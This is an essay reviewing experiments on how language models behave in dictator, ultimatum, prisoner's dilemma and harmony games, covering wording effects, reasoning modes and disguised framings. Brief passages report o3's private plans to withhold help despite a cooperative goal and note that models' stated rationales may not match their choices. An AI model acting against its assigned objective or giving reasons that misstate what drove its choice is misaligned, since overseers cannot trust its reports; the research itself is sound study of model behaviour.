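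Tossing a coin would get about 15 of 30 right. GPT-3 scored close to that on common interest, so it may have been guessing, but its score on altruism is far too low to be the result of guessing. Every alternative to the altruistic allocation pays the dictator more, so GPT-3 almost always chose selfishly when told to be altruistic.

Difficult arithmetic can't explain this, because although common interest requires adding up the amounts in each allocation, altruism only requires comparing two numbers, as self-interest does. In the example that Fan and colleagues examined, GPT-3 mixed up the numbers, which they say never happened when it had one of the two more common preferences, equality and self-interest. GPT-3.5 instead treated a higher joint income as a higher income for the recipient. This fits its worst result, 6 out of 10, when the altruistic allocation was paired with the common-interest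 one.

So GPT-3's competence at this task depended on which preference it was assigned. A researcher who only checked whether GPT-3 could be selfish would have concluded that it understood the task perfectly. A model with the same problem could easily look selfish even if it cared about others.

These are old models, but GPT-4 already got 119 of 120 choices right in 2023. It did much worse in a simple strategic game in the same paper, where it had to foresee that its opponent would take the one action that was always better for the opponent, and then pick the best reply. It picked the best reply 10% of the time with one set of payoffs and never with three others. When Fan and colleagues told it what the opponent would do, it was right every time. This is good evidence that allocation tasks require little capability, because GPT-4's errors disappeared once it no longer had to predict another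 player.

Later models also follow assigned preferences well. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave models simple dictator games taken from Charness and Rabin. Models told to care only about equity chose the equitable allocation, those told to care about efficiency chose the largest total, and those told to be self-interested chose what paid them most. With no instruction, some models chose efficiently and others tended to be selfish. Since the models can all follow the same preference when told to, their different defaults probably don't come from misreading the payoffs. Assigned preferences also affect choices in more complicated games, although *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found some divergences there.

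A model can pass this check without taking into account that the recipient cannot refuse, because the allocation that matches its assigned preferences is the same either way. Detecting that mistake requires a second game.

### Letting the recipient refuse

The ultimatum game can serve as the second game, and five of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested seemed to fail this comparison. The researchers adapted their instructions from a 2011 ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in Northeast India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000. They also told each model that it already had either 0 or 493 rupees. Each model gave 3,000 answers, 150 for every combination of game, stake and wealth.

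The table gives simple averages of Polachek and colleagues' results for the five stakes.

| Model | Share given as dictator | Share offered when the other player can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
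| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

(The appendix lists the version identifiers of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 for the models that the paper calls GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.)

The division into two groups of five has small exceptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more as dictator at the highest stake, and Sonnet 4.5 offered 40% as proposer but gave 20% as dictator when the stake was 2,000 rupees. Still, the overall pattern is clear, and the results in the bottom half of the table need an explanation.

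Some models may be committed to equal splits. An agent that wants to split evenly gives half as dictator and has no reason to change its offer when the recipient can refuse, since half is already fair and very likely to be accepted. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku seem to be such models. Einwiller and colleagues found that they hardly moved from an even split, whatever the system prompt, the amount or the unit. If passing required a higher offer in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, these models could fail while understanding both games.

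This objection is sound, but it doesn't account for any of the five models' failures. GPT-4 comes closest to splitting equally, giving between 48% and 50% as dictator at every stake, but it offered only 17% to 32% as proposer. GPT-4o shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half as dictator at three stakes, but never offered more than 40% as proposer. Kimi K1.5 gave between 25% and 47% as dictator and offered less than 1% as proposer at three of the five stakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave less than 15% in both games.

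No fixed preference over the final payoffs can explain why an agent would offer less in the ultimatum game than it gives in the dictator game. Suppose that an agent's favourite gift as dictator is 40%, and that it prefers this split to both players getting nothing. If it offers 20% as proposer, the offer is no more likely to be accepted than 40%, and the agent gets a split it likes less if it is accepted. The responder's power to refuse can therefore only raise the agent's offer or leave it unchanged.

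An agent might also give more to a recipient who can't refuse the offer than to one who can, because it feels more responsible for someone who has no say. That would be a coherent preference, and these results don't rule it out. But I think the wording of the instructions is a more likely cause than it would seem to someone who read only the averages.

Andersen and colleagues wrote their instructions to draw out low offers so that they could see how responders reacted, and Polachek and colleagues kept this language. The dictator prompt includes two sentences telling the model to give the minimum if it wants to leave with as much money as possible. The ultimatum prompt has a whole paragraph on this, including the argument that a responder who wants money will accept any positive offer. A model that finds this argument persuasive will offer less in the ultimatum game even if it knows who can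 refuse.

The wording could also combine with real confusion about which game is being played. The dictator prompt still describes the model as a "proposer" making an "offer", and never states outright that the other player can't refuse. A model that mistook this for an ultimatum game might give generously to avoid a refusal. In the real ultimatum game, the prompt's wording would then discourage that caution.

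Small changes in wording had large effects. All the prompts began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. In a second version of the ultimatum prompt, Polachek and colleagues repeated that instruction just before the model answered. They estimate by regression that the repetition raised Kimi K1.5's offers by 30 percentage points, as large as the gap between its behaviour in the two games, and Opus 4.1's by 21 points. The offers also look low compared with other work. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) reports that Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in ultimatum games, although the set of models was different.

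The same reversal appeared in at least one other experiment. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) asked an older version of GPT-3.5 comprehension questions and had it advise a person on how to divide €10. On average, it recommended giving €6.44 in the dictator game and €4.13 in the ultimatum game. A preference for equal splits would not lead it to recommend giving away nearly two thirds, so this result also needs another explanation. One guess is that the model treated the dictator game as a question about kindness and the ultimatum game as a question about bargaining, where 40% is the well-known human average.

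So the five models probably aren't equal-splitters, but it is less clear that they failed to notice the power to refuse. A better test would use the same neutral instructions in both games, except for one sentence saying whether the other player can refuse.

### What DeepSeek-R1 wrote before it answered

DeepSeek-R1 is the only one of the ten models whose reasoning Polachek and colleagues could read. It gave almost nothing as dictator, whatever the stake. Its most common offer as proposer was one rupee, but it often offered more.

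The paper prints two examples of the model's reasoning as proposer, both with 20 rupees to divide. In both, the model writes that people often reject offers below 20%, considers several amounts and settles on 5 rupees. It clearly understands that the responder can refuse and that this is a reason to offer more. Both offers were well above the model's average at this stake, which was only about 1.3 rupees.

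In the second example, much of the model's reasoning is also about what the experimenter wants. It notes that the instructions push it towards offering 1 rupee, and considers whether to give the game theorist's answer or a typical human one. This makes its dictator results harder to interpret, because the dictator prompt also said that a proposer should offer the minimum. If the model gives nothing, it may be selfish or may only be following instructions, and it could pass the comprehension check in either case.

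### A game in which nobody should defect

Another check is to change a prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating is best even for a selfish player. Economists call this a harmony game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented both games as a choice between investing in a green project, which counts as cooperating, and a blue one.

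| Choices (model/other player) | Prisoner's dilemma payoffs | Harmony game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Green/green | 5/5 | 8/8 |
| Green/blue | 2/7 | 7/7 |
| Blue/green | 7/2 | 7/7 |
| Blue/blue | 3/3 | 3/3 |

In the harmony game, green earns a player more than blue whatever the other player does. The two players always earn the same amount, so a selfish player, an altruist, an equality seeker and someone maximising the total should all choose green. In the weighted-sum formula, blue is better only if w is below −1, meaning the player would give up more than one point to reduce the other player's earnings by one. Choosing blue in a single round is therefore very good evidence of a mistake.

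The models played 20 rounds against a scripted partner in each of 18 conditions, which varied the partner's reputation, strategy and facial expressions. Three older models without built-in reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, chose green only about 60% of the time. Three newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, chose it every time. De Melo and colleagues ran only one game per condition with each reasoning model, but all 1,080 choices were correct.

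All six models scored 100% on comprehension quizzes before they played, including one on the rules, but the older models' explanations still contained mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said it chose blue because this guaranteed it at least 7 points, but it would get only 3 if the other player also chose blue. GPT-4o thought blue was safer because both players had chosen it in the previous round. The older models mostly cooperated with generous partners, but de Melo and colleagues think they were probably copying the partner rather than responding to the payoffs.

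The check matters because cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma didn't distinguish the two generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cooperated about 57% of the time, but only the newer model stopped defecting when defection no longer benefited it.

A model could also pass by always cooperating, without reading the payoffs. Labels such as Cooperate and Defect make this a serious risk. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models cooperated nearly 100% of the time under those labels, whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options Circle and Square, all four models they tested switched to a mixture of the two. The green and blue labels avoid most of this problem, and the prisoner's dilemma results rule out the rest. Against partners who tried to exploit them, the reasoning models chose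 green only 18% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, but always chose it in the harmony game.

It is less certain that reasoning explains the difference. The newer models also differ from the older ones in training and size, and they did almost as well with reasoning effort set to the minimum. None of the six open-weight models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated fully, though at least two were built to reason.

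The one defection at minimum effort may not have been a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to blue in round 5, after its partner had chosen blue four times in a row, to try to get the partner to change. It would lose 4 points in that round if the partner kept choosing blue, but could gain 1 point in each of the remaining 15 rounds if the partner changed. A single-round harmony game would rule out this explanation for a defection.

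### Reading a dictator score when a check fails

If a model can't carry out an assigned preference, its dictator-game score is close to useless as a measure of concern for others. Errors like GPT-3's don't average out over repeated questions, because they all favour the dictator. A researcher should at least test self-interest and altruism separately, and swap the order of the options to check that the model isn't answering by position.

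When a model offers the same share whether or not the recipient can refuse, the size of the share helps to explain why. An even split in both games fits a commitment to equality. Giving 40% in both is more suspect, because the model may be treating the dictator game as if the recipient could refuse, and giving enough to avoid a refusal. Asking the model directly who can refuse would help to separate these explanations.

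If a model gives more as dictator than it offers in the ultimatum game, fear of refusal is normally a poor explanation for the extra generosity, because that fear should raise its ultimatum offers at least as much. It may be a better explanation if the ultimatum instructions include reasons not to fear refusal, as Polachek and colleagues' did. The sensible next step is to repeat both games with neutral wording. If the dictator gift stays about the same, it is still reasonable to treat it as evidence of a preference or a norm.

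Failing the harmony game is less reason to doubt a model's dictator score, because the older models seem to have gone wrong mainly by reacting to their partner's moves, and the recipient in a dictator game makes no moves. The failure does make their cooperation scores hard to interpret, so a weak correlation between those scores and dictator giving would be poor evidence that the dictator game measures the wrong thing.

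A model can pass every check and still give unstable results. GPT-5.1 offered more at every stake when the other player could refuse, as it should. But as dictator it gave 13% of 2,000 rupees and 47% of 200,000, a much bigger difference than the average gap between the two games. Neither percentage alone is therefore an adequate measure of how much it cares about the recipient.

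## Turning reasoning on: small changes in giving, large changes in cooperation

A model's dictator score also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested this with five pairs, each comparing a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, with a non-reasoning one. Two of the pairs used a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen3-30B, with extended thinking switched on or off. The other three used two models from the same company that also differ in training.

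Each model played 100 single rounds of each game. As dictator, it had 100 points to share with a partner who had none. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players had 100 points and could either keep them or give them all to the other, who would receive double. In the public goods game, four players could each keep 100 points or put them into a pot that was doubled and split equally among them.

| Model | Average share given as dictator | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
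|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.496 | 95 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.420 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.473 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.297 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.488 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.276 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.410 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.321 | 96 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.500 | 100 | 64 |
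| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |

Every reasoning model gave less and cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart. Giving fell by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the pairs and by 40 points in the Qwen3-30B pair. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by at least 79 points in three pairs and hardly at all in the other two, although DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated even without reasoning, which left little room for a drop.

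The fall in giving is the more surprising result, because a dictator's choice is so simple that extra reasoning can do little to improve it. Evidently, a model's score can depend on how much it reasons even when the task requires little capability. If a new reasoning model gives less than an older model without reasoning, the cause may be the extra reasoning rather than a difference in what the two models care about.

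Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was uncertain. A dictator who might meet the recipient again has a selfish reason to share, so giving in this game may not reflect only concern for others. But a model should be more likely to notice that selfish reason when it thinks for longer, so this probably doesn't explain why giving fell.

### What the averages hide

o1 gave nothing in 16% of its trials. If it split the points evenly in all the others, its average would be 0.42 and its standard deviation 0.183, which are exactly the figures that Li and Shirado report. So o1 doesn't seem to have become slightly less generous across the board. It usually gave the same answer as GPT-4o, which split evenly 99% of the time, and occasionally kept everything. Qwen3-30B with extended thinking seems to have done something similar, but with an even split in only about a fifth of its trials.

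DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking instead gave less. R1's gifts averaged 0.276, with a standard deviation of only 0.042. That average is very close to the human average of 28% in Engel's meta-analysis, which may be a coincidence or may mean that R1 was recalling what people typically give.

The drop in cooperation looks much larger partly because the choice is all or nothing. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives loses 100 points and the partner gains 200, so an agent that follows the weighted-sum formula gives whenever w is above 0.5. A fall in w from 0.51 to 0.49 would switch it from always cooperating to never cooperating, so the drop from 95 to 16 doesn't require a large change in how much the model cares about its partner.

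The order of the options is also a problem. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, public goods game and two of their three games about punishing uncooperative players each offered two options, and the prosocial one was always Option A. Across these four games, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Option A in 396 of 400 trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking picked it in 388. These results could reflect a strong willingness to cooperate and punish, or just a tendency to pick the first option. If reasoning removes that tendency, measured cooperation will fall even if the models' preferences stay the same. Li and Shirado acknowledge that future work should randomise the order.

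GPT-4o chose Option A in only 13 of 100 trials in one of the punishment games, so it wasn't just picking the first option. A preference for the first option can't affect the dictator results, because the models answered with a number. I would therefore trust the modest fall in giving more than some of the large falls in cooperation.

### How DeepSeek-V3 can split evenly and still defect

DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, gave away 49% of its points as dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. High giving therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, and a model doesn't have to be a reasoning model to defect almost every time. Among the five reasoning models, o1 gave the most but cooperated only 16 times, while Claude gave less and cooperated 96 times.

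It is tempting to call DeepSeek-V3 inconsistent, but the inequality-averse agent from the earlier examples, with β = 0.6 and α = 1, could easily make both choices. It splits evenly as dictator, and in this prisoner's dilemma its utilities are:

| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives | 200 | 0 − 300 = −300 |
| Agent keeps | 300 − 0.6 × 300 = 120 | 100 |

The agent wants to give if its partner gives, but being the only one to give is so bad that it cooperates only if it thinks the chance of its partner cooperating is above 5/6. DeepSeek-V3 may simply have expected its partner to defect, but Li and Shirado didn't ask the models what they expected.

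Alternatively, DeepSeek-V3 may have recognised both games and given the textbook answer to each, a fair split in one and defection in the other. A researcher could test this by telling the model that its partner has already given away the 100 points. An inequality-averse agent would then give too, while a model giving the textbook answer would still defect.

If DeepSeek-V3 read the payoffs correctly, its choices are evidence against it having a simple concern for its partner's points. A weighted-sum agent with w above 0.5 would cooperate whatever it expected its partner to do.

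### Why might reasoning lower giving?

Li and Shirado took their title from an experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in which people who decided faster contributed more to a public goods game. They see the same pattern in language models, with giving as the intuitive response and greed as the calculated one. They note that later experiments with people had mixed results, and that models need not work the way people do. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggest that training on human feedback makes models cooperative by default, and that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive mindset from programs built to win zero-sum games such as poker. The suggestion about human feedback seems plausible, but the link to poker seems like a stretch, since any training that rewards high scores could teach a model to look for the highest-scoring answer.

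Reasoning could lower giving in at least three ways. It could reveal a selfish objective that the model already had. It could change the objective by leading the model to treat the prompt as a problem in which it is supposed to maximise its points. Or it could suppress a default answer, such as "half", without replacing it with a selfish aim.

Li and Shirado's other experiment helps a little, because it changed how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%. In one example, the model's last step was about uncertainty and maximising its self-interest, although the prompt hadn't given it that goal. Either a hidden selfish objective or a misreading of the task could explain this. Cooperation also fell by 57.7% when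 they asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. But such a request can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and that alone might make a model abandon its default.

The dictator results are hard to explain if reasoning models only maximise their own points. Such a model should give nothing, yet R1 reliably gave a bit more than a quarter and Claude about a third. A suppressed default is a better explanation for these two. The all-or-nothing answers of o1 and Qwen3-30B look more like the result of treating the task as a maximisation problem only some of the time.

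*HarvestBench* (2026), in which agents could pay to avoid killing animals, counts against the idea that reasoning generally uncovers selfishness. When the prompt included a moral instruction, switching reasoning off raised Claude Haiku 4.5's kill rate from 4.5% to 94.3% and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%. Without the instruction, the agents killed more than 90% of the animals with reasoning on, and switching it off made little difference. Reasoning seems to have helped the models pursue the goal in the prompt, even when that goal was to protect others. R1's giving in dictator games is consistent with this, since it gave almost nothing in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, where the instructions encouraged low gifts, and 28% here, where the prompt set no goal.

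A goal in the prompt doesn't always have this effect. The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) had a cooperative objective and could help each other at no cost to themselves, but 39.3% of o3's private thoughts contained plans to withhold help or bargain with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude Sonnet 4's thoughts contained none. More reasoning can even go together with more cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play a repeated public goods game in which they could join an institution that allowed rewards and punishments. The reasoning models mostly contributed less than the ordinary ones, as in Li and Shirado's experiments. But when the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens out of 20. (At high effort the agents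 also disagreed more. About two thirds contributed at least 15 tokens, and nearly a third contributed 5 or fewer.)

The effect of reasoning may depend on whether the model's own payoff is at stake. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had models distribute resources among others and limited how much they could write before deciding. Under this limit, the models became less fair and more focused on total returns, and DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. So thinking longer doesn't always move a model away from equality. This fits the view that reasoning lowers giving by drawing attention to the chooser's own points, though limiting a model's visible answer is quite different from switching off trained reasoning.

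If reasoning uncovered a settled objective, we would also expect giving to depend less on how a researcher describes the game. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) fitted simple rules to models' choices under some descriptions of a game and measured the error from applying those rules to other descriptions. Asking four models to reason step by step reduced this error by about 80% in games with an explicit payoff table, but increased it by 2% in the dictator game. The models were fairly weak (the largest was Llama-3.1-70B), but the result suggests that reasoning helped them find the right answer where there was one, without giving them a steadier view about sharing.

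### Telling the explanations apart

A study of language offers a good model for the experiment that is missing here. People who hear that some of the students passed usually infer that not all of them did. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that reasoning made most of the tested models less likely to draw such inferences. Reasoning might cancel a default interpretation, or it might make the model treat the question as a logic problem. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers asked both whether a sentence was true and whether it was appropriate to say. The answers should shift under both questions if reasoning cancels a default, but only under the question about truth if the model is treating the task as logic.

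The same approach would work for giving. A researcher could present one split as a game with points and another as an everyday decision with no score, and run both with reasoning on and off. If reasoning lowers giving only in the game, the model is probably treating the game as a maximisation problem. If it lowers giving in both, reasoning may have suppressed a default habit of splitting evenly, or the model may have a selfish objective. Changing the exchange rate would help to separate these explanations. When each point given up is worth three to the recipient, a selfish model still keeps everything, but a model that has only dropped the habit of halving may well give more than it did at the original rate.

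### What is known about newer models

The models Li and Shirado tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger reasoning models have replaced them. There doesn't seem to be a clean comparison of dictator giving with reasoning on and off for the leading models of 2026. Polachek and colleagues tested some newer reasoning models but didn't switch reasoning off. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) ran a dictator game with $5 to $15 on models with and without thinking, mainly to study emotion. The thinking models gave more when the researchers induced sadness, as people tend to, so their giving evidently doesn't depend only on payoffs. The models without thinking responded less consistently.

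Reasoning often affects cooperation much less in repeated games than in Li and Shirado's single-round games. Affonso found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and that R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), reasoning lowered GPT-OSS-120B's earnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma only when the model couldn't see any past moves. Newer reasoning models probably aren't defecting by mistake, since those tested by de Melo and colleagues never defected in the harmony game.

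The missing comparison is hard to run because "reasoning off" no longer means the same thing for every model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) points out that some OpenAI models can switch reasoning off completely, while Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting. The amount of reasoning with the setting "on" also varies widely between companies. It would be safer to compare several levels of reasoning effort within one model, and to report how much the model reasoned and how much it gave at each level.

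## The same split under another description

A model that splits money evenly because it cares about the recipient's payoff should split it about as evenly when the same payoffs appear in a different story. If it is instead responding to a textbook fairness problem it has recognised, it should give less when the problem looks like something else. Some researchers have tested this with small rewordings that leave the dictator game easy to recognise. Others have disguised the game, for example as a sale of foreign currency.

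### Ten wordings and two names for a bitcoin

Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator instructions and ran each ten times on eight models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They then varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's message), the amount and the unit, one at a time, with eight settings for each. Some amounts had 20 decimal places, and the units included litres of water and kilograms of rice.

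Gemini's answers varied widely after small changes in wording, while DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from an even split. Gemini was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin". It also gave away more when the amount was large, whereas people tend to give less.

Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant." made little difference to most models. The long ones that companies write for their own products sometimes mattered a lot. DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts made several models more generous, while Claude's had no clear effect. (The paper is slightly inconsistent here, since it lists DeepSeek-V3 among the models that moved but also describes it as nearly constant.)

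How the unit is abbreviated should not matter to an agent that cares how much the recipient gets, or to one that follows a sensible norm of sharing, so Gemini's scores probably contain a lot of noise. Some of that noise could come from the scoring, because each model also had to convert its own free-text answer into numbers.

The steadiness of DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku is less informative than it looks, because every version asked the model to divide a sum between itself and someone else. A model that recognised the dictator game in one wording would very likely recognise it in all ten, and also when dividing rice.

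### A game in which refusal is good news

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) went much further from the standard wording in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most were small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

In their dictator game, player A offers player B a share p of the pot, and B, unusually, can accept or reject it. If B accepts, B gets that share and A keeps the rest. If B rejects the offer, A keeps everything. Rejection therefore can't hurt A, and a selfish A should offer nothing.

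As a check, eight of the models also played a "pie game", in which A divides the pot into two accounts and B chooses which one to take. Even a selfish A should split the pot equally in this game, and the models' answers were mostly within a few points of half.

The dictator game came in three versions. In the first-person version, the model split the pot with the user. In the third-person version, the prompt described a bargaining game between two players and told the model it was Player A. In the advisor version, the model helped Player A decide. The table shows the approximate shares implied by Cook and colleagues' regressions for prompts that did not ask for a rationale.

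| Model | Splitting with the user | Playing as A | Advising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% | 30% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 47% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% | 2% |
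| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the pot made no meaningful difference to any model.

The advisor prompt reminds the model that A wants as many points as possible, which explains the low numbers in the last column. Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models followed that instruction. The high numbers are stranger, because OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 advised A to give away about half the pot, which is bad for someone who only wants points. That advice makes it harder to interpret their even splits in the other two versions as a preference of their own.

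The first two columns make a fairer comparison, since neither prompt sets a goal. Both Mistral Small models gave much more as Player A than they gave the user, and the two Phi 4 reasoning models gave somewhat more. Cook and colleagues suggest that models may be fair partly because training rewards them for pleasing the user. That explains these four models poorly, since they gave less when the user would get the money. Recognition of the game is a better explanation for them, because the third-person prompt, with its "bargaining game" and lettered players, sounds more like a textbook. But Llama 4 Maverick and Phi 4 gave the user more than they gave as Player A, so recognition can't explain all the results.

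### Estimating inequality aversion from the splits

Cook and colleagues also used the choices to estimate how strongly each model dislikes inequality. They started from the Fehr–Schmidt formula. For a pot of size 1, the value of offering a share p is:

v(p) = (1 − p) − β·max(1 − 2p, 0) − α·max(2p − 1, 0)

As before, β is the discomfort of being ahead and α the discomfort of being behind. (The paper swaps the two letters.)

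Taken literally, this formula allows only two gifts, half or nothing, depending on whether β is above 0.5. Real models give 0.4 on some runs and 0.5 on others, and a single answer of 0.4 would be enough to refute the formula. Cook and colleagues therefore added a random term to the value of each possible offer, with a size set by a parameter λ. The probability of offering p is then:

P(p) = exp(v(p)/λ) / Σ exp(v(q)/λ)

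where the sum runs over all the offers q that the model could make. Better offers are more likely, but never certain. A large λ means that the answers are close to random, and a small one means that the preference mostly determines them. Modelling the noise separately is meant to stop a model with scattered answers from looking like one with weak preferences. The researchers then searched for the values of α, β and λ that made the observed answers most likely.

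Cook and colleagues report the results as logarithms. Converted back, β is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for every model except Llama 4 Maverick, whose β is 0.17. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered nothing. For people, they cite a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi with averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two parameters. Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

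This is probably right about the direction, but the sizes are not believable. Phi 4's estimated β is 1.48. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1 because an agent with a β above 1 would, when it is ahead, throw away a dollar of its own money to narrow the gap, even if none of it went to the recipient.

The data also can't determine all three of the formula's parameters. They determine only (2β − 1)/λ, which sets how quickly answers become rarer as they move below half, and (2α + 1)/λ, which does the same above half. Phi 4's published estimates are α = 1.82, β = 1.48 and λ = 0.31. The values α = 0.24, β = 0.81 and λ = 0.10 predict almost exactly the same choices, with much milder preferences and less noise.

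A model whose answers peak at half must still have a β above 0.5, which is higher than either human average, but those answers don't tell us about α. Varying the exchange rate between the two players, as Cox and Sadiraj did with people, would help to estimate the sizes of both parameters.

Even a perfect estimate would not show that a model dislikes inequality, because a norm can produce the same formula. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes dictators as experiencing psychological disutility when they depart from the norm of an equal split. The disutility depends on how inclined they are to follow rules and how far they depart. If it is proportional to the shortfall, it equals φ·(0.5 − p), where φ measures the inclination to follow rules. This matches the inequality term in the Fehr–Schmidt formula with φ = 2β. In an ordinary dictator game, then,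 no number of choices can distinguish an agent that dislikes inequality from one that follows a norm of equal splits, though changing the game's description might.

### Reasons borrowed from the ultimatum game

When Cook and colleagues asked the models to justify their offers, the answers tended to mention fairness and research on ultimatum games. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that offers around 40–50% are "commonly accepted" in game theory. Gemma 3 argued, as a game theorist would, that a rational player will take something rather than nothing.

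Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game, not to this one. Here the proposer keeps the whole pot if the offer is refused, so neither model had any reason to make its offer acceptable. The generous and selfish models seem to have made the same mistake and differed mainly in which part of the literature they recalled.

This is some of the best evidence that models draw on known experiments when they play these games, and it suggests that Phi 4 made its offer partly out of unnecessary caution. The prompt's mention of offers and rejections is partly responsible. A prompt in which the recipient makes no decision might produce fewer of these mistakes.

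It is less clear that the recalled research caused the offers. A model can write a reason that had little to do with its choice, and Cook and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of knowledge from that of preference. They saw the same kind of recognition in the paper's job-search task, where many AI models immediately identified the economic model behind the prompt.

Newer models probably recognise these games at least as easily. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) lists their knowledge of economic theory, which far exceeds a layperson's, as a reason not to treat them as typical human subjects. To address this, some researchers recommend unfamiliar scenarios, while Gui and Toubia, whom Cook and colleagues cite, recommend telling the model what the experiment varies.

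### Selling yen at half price

Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a decision about how large a discount to offer. In one version, the user has come home from Japan with yen that a currency exchange would buy at full value, and an acquaintance who is moving there wants to buy them. If the yen are worth $1,000 and the user offers a 50% discount, the user ends up with $500 and the acquaintance gains $500, as in an even split. In other versions, a landlord considers a rent reduction, or a currency trader offers a discount to an institutional buyer.

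For the five models with published estimates, the table compares the ordinary game with two of the disguised games. The landlord column gives results for two versions.

| Model | Splitting with the user | Yen discount | Rent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 39% | 22% and 6% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 53% | 16% and 6% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 16% | 23% and 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 13% | 26% and 28% |
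| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% and 12% |

Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. OLMo 2's discount fell from 39% to about 17% when the prompt asked for a rationale, although asking for one had made no difference in the ordinary game.

According to Cook and colleagues, the models' reasoning suggests that the disguises work partly by leading the models away from the research on dictator and ultimatum games. Both the general drop in giving and the rise in Gemma 3's giving fit this explanation. Gemma 3 gave nothing when the problem looked like game theory, but gave an ordinary-looking discount when it looked like a rent negotiation.

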